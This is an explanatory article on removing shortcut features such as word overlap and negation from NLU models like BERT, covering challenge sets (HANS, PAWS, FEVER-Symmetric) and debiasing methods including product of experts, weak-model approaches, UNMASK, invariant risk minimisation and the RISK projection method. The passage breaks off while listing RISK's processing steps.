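# Debiasing language-understanding models without bias labels by removing shortcut features from their representations

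## Shortcut features in language-understanding datasets

Natural language understanding (NLU) is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with the meaning of text. Its tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions have the same meaning. Researchers usually train a model on a large set of labelled examples and then test it on more examples from the same source. A model can do well on that test by relying on a shortcut feature, an incidental property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. An intended feature is a property that the task's designers wanted to test, and it keeps its relation to the label when the data change. Debiasing means getting a model to rely on intended features instead of shortcuts. Some debiasing methods try to do this by acting on the model's internal representation of a text, without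 anyone having labelled the shortcuts beforehand.

Different papers use the word "bias" for different things, as Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) point out in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They define it statistically, as a link between a feature and the label that differs substantially between training and test. A job applicant's gender can be such a feature in a hiring system, where relying on it is mainly a fairness problem. The word "never" can also be one in a reading task, where relying on it leads to wrong answers on new text. In work on NLU datasets, "bias" nearly always means a surface pattern like the word "never", not social prejudice.

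### Three tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". The standard training set is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset (MNLI). In one MNLI pair, the premise includes "Jobs has never really let this idea go", and the hypothesis, "Jobs never held onto an idea for long", contradicts it.

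Fact verification pairs a claim with a sentence of evidence that supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide. The dataset for this task is FEVER (Fact Extraction and Verification). One of its claims is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life. According to the evidence, Williams was in a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, so the label is "refutes".

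Paraphrase identification uses Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of about 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. The model has to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" would count as paraphrases. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark collection that includes QQP, reports that the classes are uneven, with 63% of the pairs not being paraphrases.

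### How shortcuts get into the data

MNLI's hypotheses were crowdsourced from many paid online workers, who each wrote a share of them. People who have to write many sentences soon develop routines. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", and an easy way to write something that follows from it is to delete a few of its words. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that entailed hypotheses are shorter on average than neutral ones, which suggests that workers trimmed premises this way. A hypothesis made by trimming consists almost entirely of words from the premise.

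Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, measured both patterns in all three training sets. They measured word overlap as the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For negation, they counted how often the second sentence (in FEVER, the claim) contained one of six words such as "not", "never" or "any". "Positive" below covers entailment, support and paraphrase, and "negative" covers contradiction, refutation and non-paraphrase.

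| Training set | Mean overlap, positive pairs | Mean overlap, all others | Negation word present, negative pairs | Negation word present, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| FEVER | 0.19 | 0.15 | 16.4% | 1.2% |
| QQP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 6.2% | 4.0% |

The link between word overlap and entailment is much stronger at the extreme than the modest differences in average overlap suggest. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule that full overlap means entailment, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can account for them with a second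 shortcut about negation. The exceptions also make up less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly 393,000 training pairs, so a model that gets all of them wrong is barely penalized in training.

FEVER's claims are also artificial. Annotators altered existing claims to produce false ones, often by adding a negation. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) estimate that when "did not" appears in a training claim, the label is "refutes" 83% of the time. They also trained a classifier on the claims alone, without evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a different model reached 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

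World knowledge explains little of a claim-only classifier's accuracy, although many claims can be checked from general knowledge. To test its effect, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model twice, once with word vectors learned from other text and once with random vectors. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned vectors and only slightly lower, 54.1%, with the random ones.

Quora's users wrote the questions in QQP for their own purposes, so the shortcut comes from how the questions were paired. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes the non-paraphrases as chosen heuristically, for instance by pairing questions on similar topics. Such pairs seldom consist of the same words in a different order. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, counted only about 1,000 pairs in QQP with identical sets of words, and 80%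 of those are paraphrases. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that a small classifier given only overlap features labels almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would be correct for 63%.

Overlap, negation and give-away claims are the shortcuts that researchers have studied most in these three datasets. The survey by Du, He and colleagues lists others, such as the position of the answer in a passage and the style of the writing. Some shortcuts can be found only by closely inspecting individual predictions. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) show an MNLI pair in which the premise is about raising national saving to 19 and the hypothesis is that national savings are now 18. The correct label is "contradiction", but their model predicted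 "entailment". An attribution method, which scores how much each input word contributed to a prediction, traced this prediction to the number 18.

### Tests on which the shortcut fails

An in-distribution test set comes from the same process as the training data, so it contains the same shortcuts and cannot reveal whether a model uses them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from a different process. A challenge set is an OOD test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers.

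HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues, is the challenge set for word overlap. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains all the words of the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", so the rule "full overlap means entailment" gives the correct label, "entailment". This is a biased example because the shortcut points to the right label. If we swap the two nouns in the hypothesis to get "The doctor paid the actor", the rule still gives "entailment", but the correct label is "non-entailment" because the premise says that the actor paid the doctor. The altered pair is a counter-biased example. A bias-free example would have no such overlap.

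HANS covers three versions of the rule. The broadest is that a premise entails any sentence made of its words. A narrower one is that it entails any unbroken stretch of its words, but "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". The narrowest is that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The four models they trained on MNLI came close to doing this, as they were nearly always right on the entailment half and mostly below 10% on the other half. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.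 Crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so the models' low scores are not simply due to the sentences being too hard.

Schuster and colleagues built FEVER-Symmetric by hand. For each claim-evidence pair, they wrote a second pair that has the same label but states a contrary fact. For example, one original claim is that Aristotle spent time in Athens, and its evidence is about Plato's Academy. The new claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and the new evidence supports it. Pairing each claim with the other claim's evidence gives two more pairs, both with the opposite label. Each claim therefore appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes", so the words "did not" do not help predict the label. The 239 original pairs yield 956 pairs, half with each label, and there is no "not enough information" class.

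Later papers usually count 717 pairs in this first version, which is three new pairs for each of the 239 originals, without the originals themselves. A claim-only classifier that was right about every original would score one third on those 717 pairs, rather than the one half it would score with the originals included. On their data page, Schuster and colleagues also offer a second version, with 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing, and warn that results on such a small set vary from one training run to the next.

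PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests whether models trained on QQP rely on word overlap, as HANS does for MNLI. Zhang and colleagues used a program to swap words of the same grammatical type within a sentence and a language model to select natural-sounding results, producing pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Annotators corrected or rejected flawed sentences. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the final set includes only pairs where at least four agreed. The part built from Quora questions has 12,665 pairs, of which 677 are for evaluation.

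Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would give around 70% accuracy. BERT gets 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on PAWS, which is about what it would get by always answering "paraphrase". A model can therefore gain a great deal on PAWS just by labeling fewer pairs as paraphrases, so accuracy on each class is more informative than overall accuracy. *Mind the Trade-off* reports that BERT gets 96.9% on the paraphrases and 9.8% on the rest.

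### Representations, directions and projections

BERT is a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018 after training it on more than three billion words of general text. Most of the experiments on these datasets use it, although it is small by present standards. Fine-tuning adapts BERT to a task by adding an output layer and continuing training on the task's labelled examples. Standard fine-tuning, which papers often call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set without correcting for shortcuts.

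BERT takes the two sentences of a pair as one input sequence that starts with a special marker, [CLS]. It computes a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, for every token. The last-layer vector at the [CLS] position, z, serves as a summary of the whole pair. The output layer is a linear classifier. For each label k, it has a weight vector w_k, also 768 numbers long, and a constant b_k, and it computes the score w_k · z + b_k. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The model predicts the label with the highest score. Any feature it uses from the pair, intended or shortcut, can therefore affect the prediction only through z.

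The vector z is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A direction is an arrow from the origin, and a feature lies along a direction if moving the point that way corresponds to more of the feature. A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by combining a few directions, like a line or a plane through the origin of ordinary space. Orthogonal projection moves a point to the nearest point in a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are directions of length one at right angles to each other, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto their subspace, and Pz is the part of z that lies in it. The remainder, z − Pz, is at right angles to the subspace, and a classifier that receives only Pz has no access to this remainder.

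Suppose a representation has two axes, a horizontal one for whether the hypothesis follows from the premise and a vertical one for word overlap. The hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" is at (2, 3). "The doctor paid the actor" has the same overlap but doesn't follow from the premise, so it is at (−2, 3). A classifier that has learned from MNLI to use both axes might add the coordinates and answer "entailment" whenever the sum is above zero. The sums are 5 and 1, so it answers "entailment" for both and is wrong about the second. Projecting both points onto the horizontal axis gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The sums are now 2 and −2, so both answers are right.

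The picture simplifies the problem by placing the two features at right angles. If the overlap arrow were at 60 degrees to the horizontal, projecting it onto the horizontal axis would keep half its length. In BERT's 768 dimensions, we also don't know in advance which directions correspond to which features. Wu and Gui's *Less is Better* (2022) starts from this setting and introduces RISK, a method that treats the [CLS] vector as a mixture of intended and redundant features and tries to learn a projection that retains the intended ones.

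### When nobody has listed the shortcuts

A fairly direct remedy for a known shortcut is to add training examples where it fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP, and BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0% with no loss on QQP. But the remedy can fail. When McCoy and colleagues left out pairs with passive sentences that are entailments but kept other passive pairs that are not, BERT scored 0% on the omitted kind, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

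BERT may already encode the grammatical features that HANS requires. McCoy and colleagues note that the same pre-trained model does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects, yet fails completely when HANS swaps the two. They attribute much of the failure to MNLI, which gives little indication of how grammar affects inference. If they are right, the problem is to make the classifier depend on the features the model may already have.

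All of this assumes that someone has identified the shortcut. Utama and colleagues, in their paper on unknown biases, call a bias unknown when people's knowledge of it is too imprecise to identify the examples that contain it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives a reason to doubt that a model can be moved towards intended features in that situation. In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive verdict, but only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to disappear when the reviewers change, and the correlations alone do not show which is which. Negation is a harder case, because a model needs it to read a sentence correctly even where it also works as a shortcut. Eisenstein argues that distinguishing harmful correlations from harmless ones requires knowledge of the task. A method that works without a list of shortcuts must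 get that knowledge from another source or replace it with an assumption.

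## Why bias labels run short, and the case for working in representation space

A bias label records whether a training example contains a given shortcut. Annotating all of MNLI by hand would be expensive, so researchers who know of a shortcut usually build a bias-only model, which is restricted to predicting an example's label from that shortcut alone. If the model gives the correct label a high probability, the shortcut is enough to get that example right, so the probability works as a graded bias label.

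### Bias-only models for known shortcuts

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) built bias-only models that receive the hypothesis without the premise for NLI, and the claim without the evidence for FEVER. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues modelled word-overlap bias with a simple classifier trained on features such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Both teams had to know the shortcut beforehand.

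Deleting negations and shared words from the input would also remove information the task requires. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) makes this point about the biases it studies. Methods with a bias-only model therefore leave the input unchanged and adjust how much the main model learns from each example.

The best-known way to do this is the product of experts. During training, it combines the two models' predictions as

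p_combined = softmax(log p_bias + log p_main).

The product of experts multiplies the main model's and the bias-only model's probabilities for each label, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The training loss depends on this combined prediction, but only the main model is used at test time. In ordinary training, each example pushes up the score of its correct label by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. Under the product of experts, p is the combined probability, so the push is small when the bias-only model is confident and right.

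"The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Suppose that the same premise paired with "The doctor paid the actor" is labeled "neutral". Suppose also that, for both pairs, a bias-only model based on overlap gives "entailment" 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model gives the correct label 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. In ordinary training, each pair pushes the main model with a strength of 0.4, which is one minus the probability of the correct label. For the entailment pair, the product of experts gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the correct label and 0.01 for each of the others. The correct label's probability rescales to 0.96, which leaves a push of 0.04. For the neutral pair, the correct label gets 0.03, "entailment" gets 0.18 and the third label gets 0.01. The correct label's probability rescales to 0.14, so the push is 0.86.

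Other methods scale each example's loss. Example reweighting multiplies it by 1 − β, where β is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplies it by (1 − β)², which further reduces the influence of biased examples.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues introduced confidence regularisation, which changes the training target instead of the weight. They first train a "teacher", a copy of the main model, in the ordinary way. They then raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β, rescale them to add up to one, and train the main model to reproduce the result. If the teacher gives the correct label 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the target becomes 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31 for the entailment pair, but stays close to the original for the neutral pair, at 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. The main model still learns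 from the biased pair, but is trained to predict its label with less confidence.

| Training method | Push on the correct label, biased pair | Push on the correct label, counter-biased pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Example reweighting | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Debiased focal loss | 0.004 | 0.36 |
| Product of experts | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.22 | 0.18 |

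In this example, only the product of experts pushes the model harder on the counter-biased pair than ordinary training does. Confidence regularisation lowers the main model's probability for the biased pair's correct label, because that probability, 0.6, is above the softened target of 0.38.

All these methods extend to several shortcuts at once. For the product of experts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train one bias-only model per shortcut and multiply their predictions. But someone still has to identify each shortcut and build a model for it.

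### Weak models for unknown shortcuts

Several methods replace the hand-designed bias-only model with an ordinary model that is too weak to learn the task well. The assumption is that a weak model will pick up shortcuts first, including ones nobody has described.

In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues tested this assumption with an artificial shortcut. They added a digit to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses, and in most of these the digit encoded the correct label. Early in training, BERT got nearly 100% on test pairs where the digit matched the correct label and nearly 0% on pairs where it didn't. A snapshot of BERT from this stage is not confident enough to serve as the bias-only model. Most of its predictions have a probability of about 0.4, when guessing among three labels gives 0.33. Utama and colleagues therefore train a separate copy of BERT for several passes over a small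 sample, which makes it overconfident. They use 2,000 pairs and three passes for MNLI, and 500 pairs and four passes for QQP. They chose these settings using only the training data, by looking for a model that labels about 60% to 70% of unseen training pairs correctly and is nearly always confident.

To see whether the stand-in, a BERT trained on a small sample, captures real shortcuts, they trained ten of them on different samples of MNLI. The stand-ins got 79–85% on development pairs that a simple overlap classifier gets right, and 56–59% on those it gets wrong. When the pairs were split by a hypothesis-only classifier instead, the stand-ins got 72–77% and 48–50%. They therefore rely on both shortcuts. They also score well above chance on the pairs where each shortcut fails, so they have learned other things too, some of which may be part of the intended task. The method discounts examples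 that the stand-in gets right for good reasons as well as those it gets right by a shortcut.

Utama and colleagues try to recover some of the lost training signal by gradually flattening the stand-in model's probabilities, so that biased examples regain weight late in training. A little flattening improves in-distribution accuracy. Flattening the probabilities completely reduced performance on PAWS to that of standard fine-tuning, so BERT can relearn the shortcut even late in training.

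Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, make the stand-in weak by limiting its size. They fine-tune TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with 110 million for the usual BERT, on the whole training set and combine it with the main model in a product of experts. TinyBERT reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI. On HANS it correctly classifies 99.8% of the entailments and 0.4% of the non-entailments, almost exactly what the overlap rule would get.

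Sanh and colleagues also sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 46% of them it had predicted "contradiction", and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. In 51% it had predicted "entailment", and in most of these the two sentences shared at least five words. The categories came from earlier research, so the count could only confirm known shortcuts. But while sorting, they noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to trigger "contradiction", so a weak model can expose patterns that its designers were not looking for.

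In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attach a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers instead of using a separate model. They chose a low layer because earlier work found that the lower layers mainly encode words and syntax. The classifier gives each token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the classifier's prediction. During training, they add random noise to each token's vector in proportion to this weight, so that the later layers cannot rely on the same information. They also reduce the main model's loss on pairs where the small classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.8.

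The small classifier can learn more than shortcuts. One MNLI contradiction pairs "well his knees were bothering him yeah" with "He was in tip-top condition". The sentences share almost no words and contain no negation, yet a small classifier trained in the ordinary way gave the correct label a probability of 0.77, so it had apparently learned something about their meaning. Ghaddar and colleagues prevent this by scaling down the small classifier's loss on pairs that are still hard for the main model, which reduced the probability in this example to about zero.

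Their method already acts partly on the representation, but the noise improves accuracy less than the reweighting does. Accuracy on HANS was 71.2% with both, 68.6% without the noise and 62.8% without reweighting the main model's examples, compared with 62.4% for standard fine-tuning. They acknowledge choosing their settings on the challenge sets, which brings in some knowledge of the shortcuts.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent method, *DBR* (divergence-based regularization), that works on individual words. They first fine-tune BERT normally and use an attribution method to find the three tokens in each pair that contribute most to the correct label. They then train a second BERT on the original pairs, adding a penalty if masking these tokens changes its prediction. Masking every pair would destroy too much meaning, so they mask each pair with a probability that rises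 with the confidence of a small bias-only model that receives only the three tokens.

Li and colleagues point out that the most influential token may be genuine evidence for the label rather than a shortcut. Masking "excellent" in "The movie I saw last night is so excellent" removes the reason for the label. Some of the selected tokens are also odd candidates for shortcuts. In MNLI, the selected words most strongly linked to "entailment" were "the" and "and". The small model reaches 97% accuracy on MNLI from three tokens, but Li and colleagues used the correct label to select those tokens and took the test pairs from the training set, so the result doesn't show that three words are usually enough to predict the label.

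### Two arguments for acting on the representation

In *Less is Better*, Wu and Gui count weak models as supervision too, because a second model still has to identify the biased examples. They give two reasons for acting on the representation instead.

The lists of shortcuts behind bias labels are incomplete. Shortcuts are hard to define and differ between datasets, so a list made for MNLI may be useless for QQP, and no list will cover shortcuts that are unusual or hard to learn. A shortcut can also be present in an input without driving the prediction. A method that discounts every pair with a negation assumes that the model relies on negation in all of them. The model's representation is closer to its decision than the input is, so Wu and Gui expect it to be a better place to intervene.

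Their only evidence that a shortcut can be present without the model using it is one MNLI pair. The pair contains a shortcut that points to "entailment" and a negation that points to "contradiction", and BERT answers "neutral". This is weak evidence, because the two opposing shortcuts could both have affected BERT's scores without either determining its answer.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) provides a much better test of both arguments. The discovery stage of its pipeline looks for shortcuts in a dataset, and the verification stage checks whether a particular model relies on them.

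In the discovery stage, GPT-4o received a description of the task and small batches of unlabelled MNLI pairs, with instructions to propose surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. The pipeline ran these rules on 5,000 labelled pairs, kept those with a statistically significant link to a label, and checked the link again on held-out pairs. It then grouped rules that tend to apply to the same pairs and selected the ten with the best scores for strength, frequency and precision.

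The verification stage first checks whether the model overpredicts the associated label on pairs where the rule applies but that label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites pairs so the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a rule as used if these edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

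They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same type with stronger pre-training. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the label when the rule applies with the odds when it does not.

| Rule found in MNLI | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
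| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | Yes | No |
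| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | Yes | No |
| Word such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but a negative one in only one of them | Contradiction | 8.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | No | No |

BERT uses nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa uses six, although both were trained on the same data. This supports the argument that a model doesn't necessarily use every shortcut present in its training data. Counting how often each rule matches the label in MNLI would give the same result for both models, so only testing the models could reveal the difference.

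The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is stronger evidence than the result for any single rule. One person checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that five no longer clearly had their original label. Such mistakes can lower the predicted probability even if the model does not use the rule. But both models received the same edited pairs, so these mistakes don't easily explain why only BERT reacted to three of the rules.

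The rule that neither model appears to use is a less convincing case, even though its link to the label is the strongest of all the rules. The test had only 27 edited pairs for it, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drop for two of the rules that BERT does use.

Film reviews give a clearer example of correlation without reliance. The same pipeline found words, such as "stupid" and "superb", that predict a review's verdict with an average odds ratio of about five. When GPT-4o removed these words without changing the verdict, BERT's probabilities moved by less than one point on average. None of the 13 rules with enough examples to test passed the test.

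The results are less favourable to the argument about incomplete lists. A full run on MNLI cost about ten dollars in model fees, so drawing up a list is no longer laborious, and repeating the process on a new dataset deals with much of the variation between datasets. In online comments labelled for toxicity, the pipeline found terms for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked. It also found a pattern they had not marked, frequent use of the word "you".

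Even so, all ten MNLI rules concern word overlap, negation and similar absolute words, or length, which researchers had studied for years. GPT-4o may have encountered their papers in its training data. The MNLI results therefore show that a language model can recover known shortcuts, but they are little evidence that it can find shortcuts nobody has noticed. Ravuru and Srivastava also state that the pipeline cannot find shortcuts that depend on style, topic or meaning, because a program has to be able to check each rule in the text. A writing style that predicts the label could still affect the representation without appearing on any list of rules.

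The evidence that models use shortcut features also does not directly show how their representations encode those features. Ravuru and Srivastava edited inputs and compared outputs without examining the models' internals. Even a feature present in the representation may not affect the prediction. For example, the [CLS] vector may encode word overlap along a direction to which the output layer gives no weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise a further objection to removing features from a representation: a hypothesis-only model's features can include information that the full task requires.

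### Why input-label pairs cannot identify a shortcut

Suppose that in some training set, every hypothesis with high overlap followed from its premise and no other hypothesis did. A classifier that used only overlap and a classifier that used only meaning would then both be right every time. This is an identifiability problem, because the pairs and their labels don't determine which feature is intended.

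Sanh and colleagues came close to this situation when they put a digit in front of 20,000 MNLI hypotheses and varied how often it matched the label. When the digit matched in at least 60% of pairs, the product of experts was more robust than standard fine-tuning, but its accuracy dropped too as the share approached 100%. The main model learns to avoid the shortcut from pairs on which the weak model is confidently wrong, and by then hardly any of those pairs were left.

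MNLI contains counterexamples to its shortcuts, such as the 261 pairs with full overlap and no entailment. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that such counterexamples are not, in general, enough to identify the intended feature.

In their example, a label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two features that are also 0 or 1. X₁ matches the label in 75% of cases and X₂ in 85%. Both match in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. At least two different processes could have produced these figures:

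- X₁ is the intended feature and matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. X₂ is a shortcut that matches 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, which averages 85%.
- X₂ is the intended feature and matches 85% of the time everywhere. X₁ is a shortcut that matches 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, which averages 75%.

Once the two halves are mixed, the processes yield exactly the same distribution of features and labels, so more data would only give a more precise estimate of that distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever a shortcut is related to the label, another process with different intended features can generate the same data.

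The problem also appears in tests on images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset the digit's shape determines the label and its colour is the shortcut, and in the other the roles are reversed. In the test data, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. Standard training scored 14.5% when shape was the intended feature and 80.1% when colour was. Learning from Failure, a method that relies on a weak model, showed the same pattern, with 21.2% and 74.2%. EIIL, which uses a standard model's predictions to guess how to divide the data, showed the opposite pattern, with 67.2% and 17.8%. Each method had a built-in preference for one kind of feature and did well only when that feature was the intended one.

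Debiasing without bias labels could still work on MNLI, because the proof assumes that input-label pairs are the only source of information, and in practice there are others. BERT has learned about language from pre-training, and GPT-4o receives a description of the task when it proposes rules for UNMASK. Weak-model methods assume that the weak model uses mainly shortcuts. This is plausible for HANS, where the overlap rule is much simpler than grammar. In restaurant reviews, however, "amazing" is both easy to learn and a good reason to predict a positive verdict, so a weak model would wrongly flag it as a shortcut.

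Working in representation space does not remove the problem either. A model computes its representation from the input, so a projection learned only from representations and labels has no additional information about which features are intended and must also rely on an assumption.

### What environment labels add

In Lin and colleagues' example, we could easily tell the two processes apart if we knew which half of the data each case came from. We would check which feature matches the label equally often in both halves. Each half is an environment, a part of the data collected under particular conditions, such as from one website or in one year. An environment label records where an example came from, but not whether it contains a shortcut.

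Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses environment labels to look for features whose relation to the label is stable. Its goal is a representation for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. The usual version multiplies the model's scores by a number w, which stays fixed at 1, and adds a penalty to the loss:

Σₑ [ Rₑ + λ (dRₑ/dw)² ].

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and dRₑ/dw is its slope at w = 1. The slope is zero if scaling all scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The weight of the penalty is λ.

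Suppose a shortcut matches a two-way label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A model that predicts the label from this shortcut with 80% confidence is overconfident in the first environment, where smaller scores would be better, and underconfident in the second, where larger scores would be better. Both slopes differ from zero, so the model incurs a penalty. If the model instead predicts with the same confidence from an intended feature that matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, both slopes are zero.

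In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on three text classification tasks: whether a book review is helpful, the topic of a news article and the genre of a film. They added a shortcut to each task in three ways, such as inserting a word that tends to match the label. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and its relation to the label was reversed in the out-of-distribution test data. IRM beat standard training on that test data in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. It scored 2 to 12 points lower than standard training on in-distribution data, where the shortcut still helped.

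IRM's advantage depends entirely on the shortcut's strength differing between environments. When the shortcut was equally strong in both, IRM had nothing to penalise and behaved like standard training, although even small differences helped. A strong penalty can also remove useful information. In film reviews where an actor's name served as a shortcut for the verdict, the strongest penalty greatly reduced the effect of a misleading name, but overall OOD accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%.

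In these experiments the researchers knew the shortcut and used it to build the environments. Ready-made divisions may be much less useful. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues that used MNLI's genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations, as environments and found little benefit. Perhaps crowd workers wrote hypotheses in much the same way for every genre, so the shortcuts hardly varied. Dranker and colleagues got better results when they built environments around a known bias. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on a frozen model, so their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

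### The assumptions that replace bias labels

Each family of methods replaces bias labels with an assumption about how shortcuts differ from intended features. RISK, Wu and Gui's method, is in the last row.

| Method | What people supply | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model for a known shortcut | A description of the shortcut | The description covers the shortcuts that the main model would otherwise use |
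| Small-sample BERT, TinyBERT or a classifier on a lower layer | A way of keeping the second model weak | What a weak model learns with confidence is mostly shortcuts |
| DBR | The number of tokens to mask | The most influential tokens are mostly ones that the task does not require |
| UNMASK | A description of the task and a capable language model | The language model proposes the important shortcuts, and a program can detect them in the text |
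| Invariant risk minimisation | Environment labels | The shortcut's relation to the label varies between environments, and the intended feature's does not |
| RISK | The size of the subspace and the weight of the projection loss | Biased and bias-free examples share the intended features, and a few directions are enough to hold them |

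## How RISK recovers a low-dimensional subspace of intended features

RISK adds a small network between BERT's [CLS] vector and the output layer and trains the whole model together. Its design is based on the distinction *Less is Better* makes between intended and redundant features in the [CLS] vector. Intended features are informative and shared by biased and bias-free examples. All other features are redundant, including shortcuts, information irrelevant to the task, and information that is relevant but unreliable.

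For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails both "The actor paid the doctor" and "Someone gave a physician money". The first pair is a biased example for the word-overlap shortcut, and the second is bias-free because its sentences share no words. Who paid whom matters in both pairs, so it counts as an intended feature, while high overlap occurs only in the first pair and counts as redundant. Wu and Gui expect a small subspace fitted to all the examples to keep what the examples share and leave out shortcuts automatically.

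### From the [CLS] vector to a prediction

RISK processes a sentence pair in five steps:

1. BERT computes the [CLS] vector z, which has 768 numbers.
2. An encoder, a network with three layers, compresses z into a shorter vector.
3. The Recovery Layer multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix A with d rows. The result is a code ẑ of only d numbers.
4. A decoder, built as a mirror image of the encoder, tries to rebuild z from ẑ.
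5. A linear classifier computes a score for each label from ẑ.

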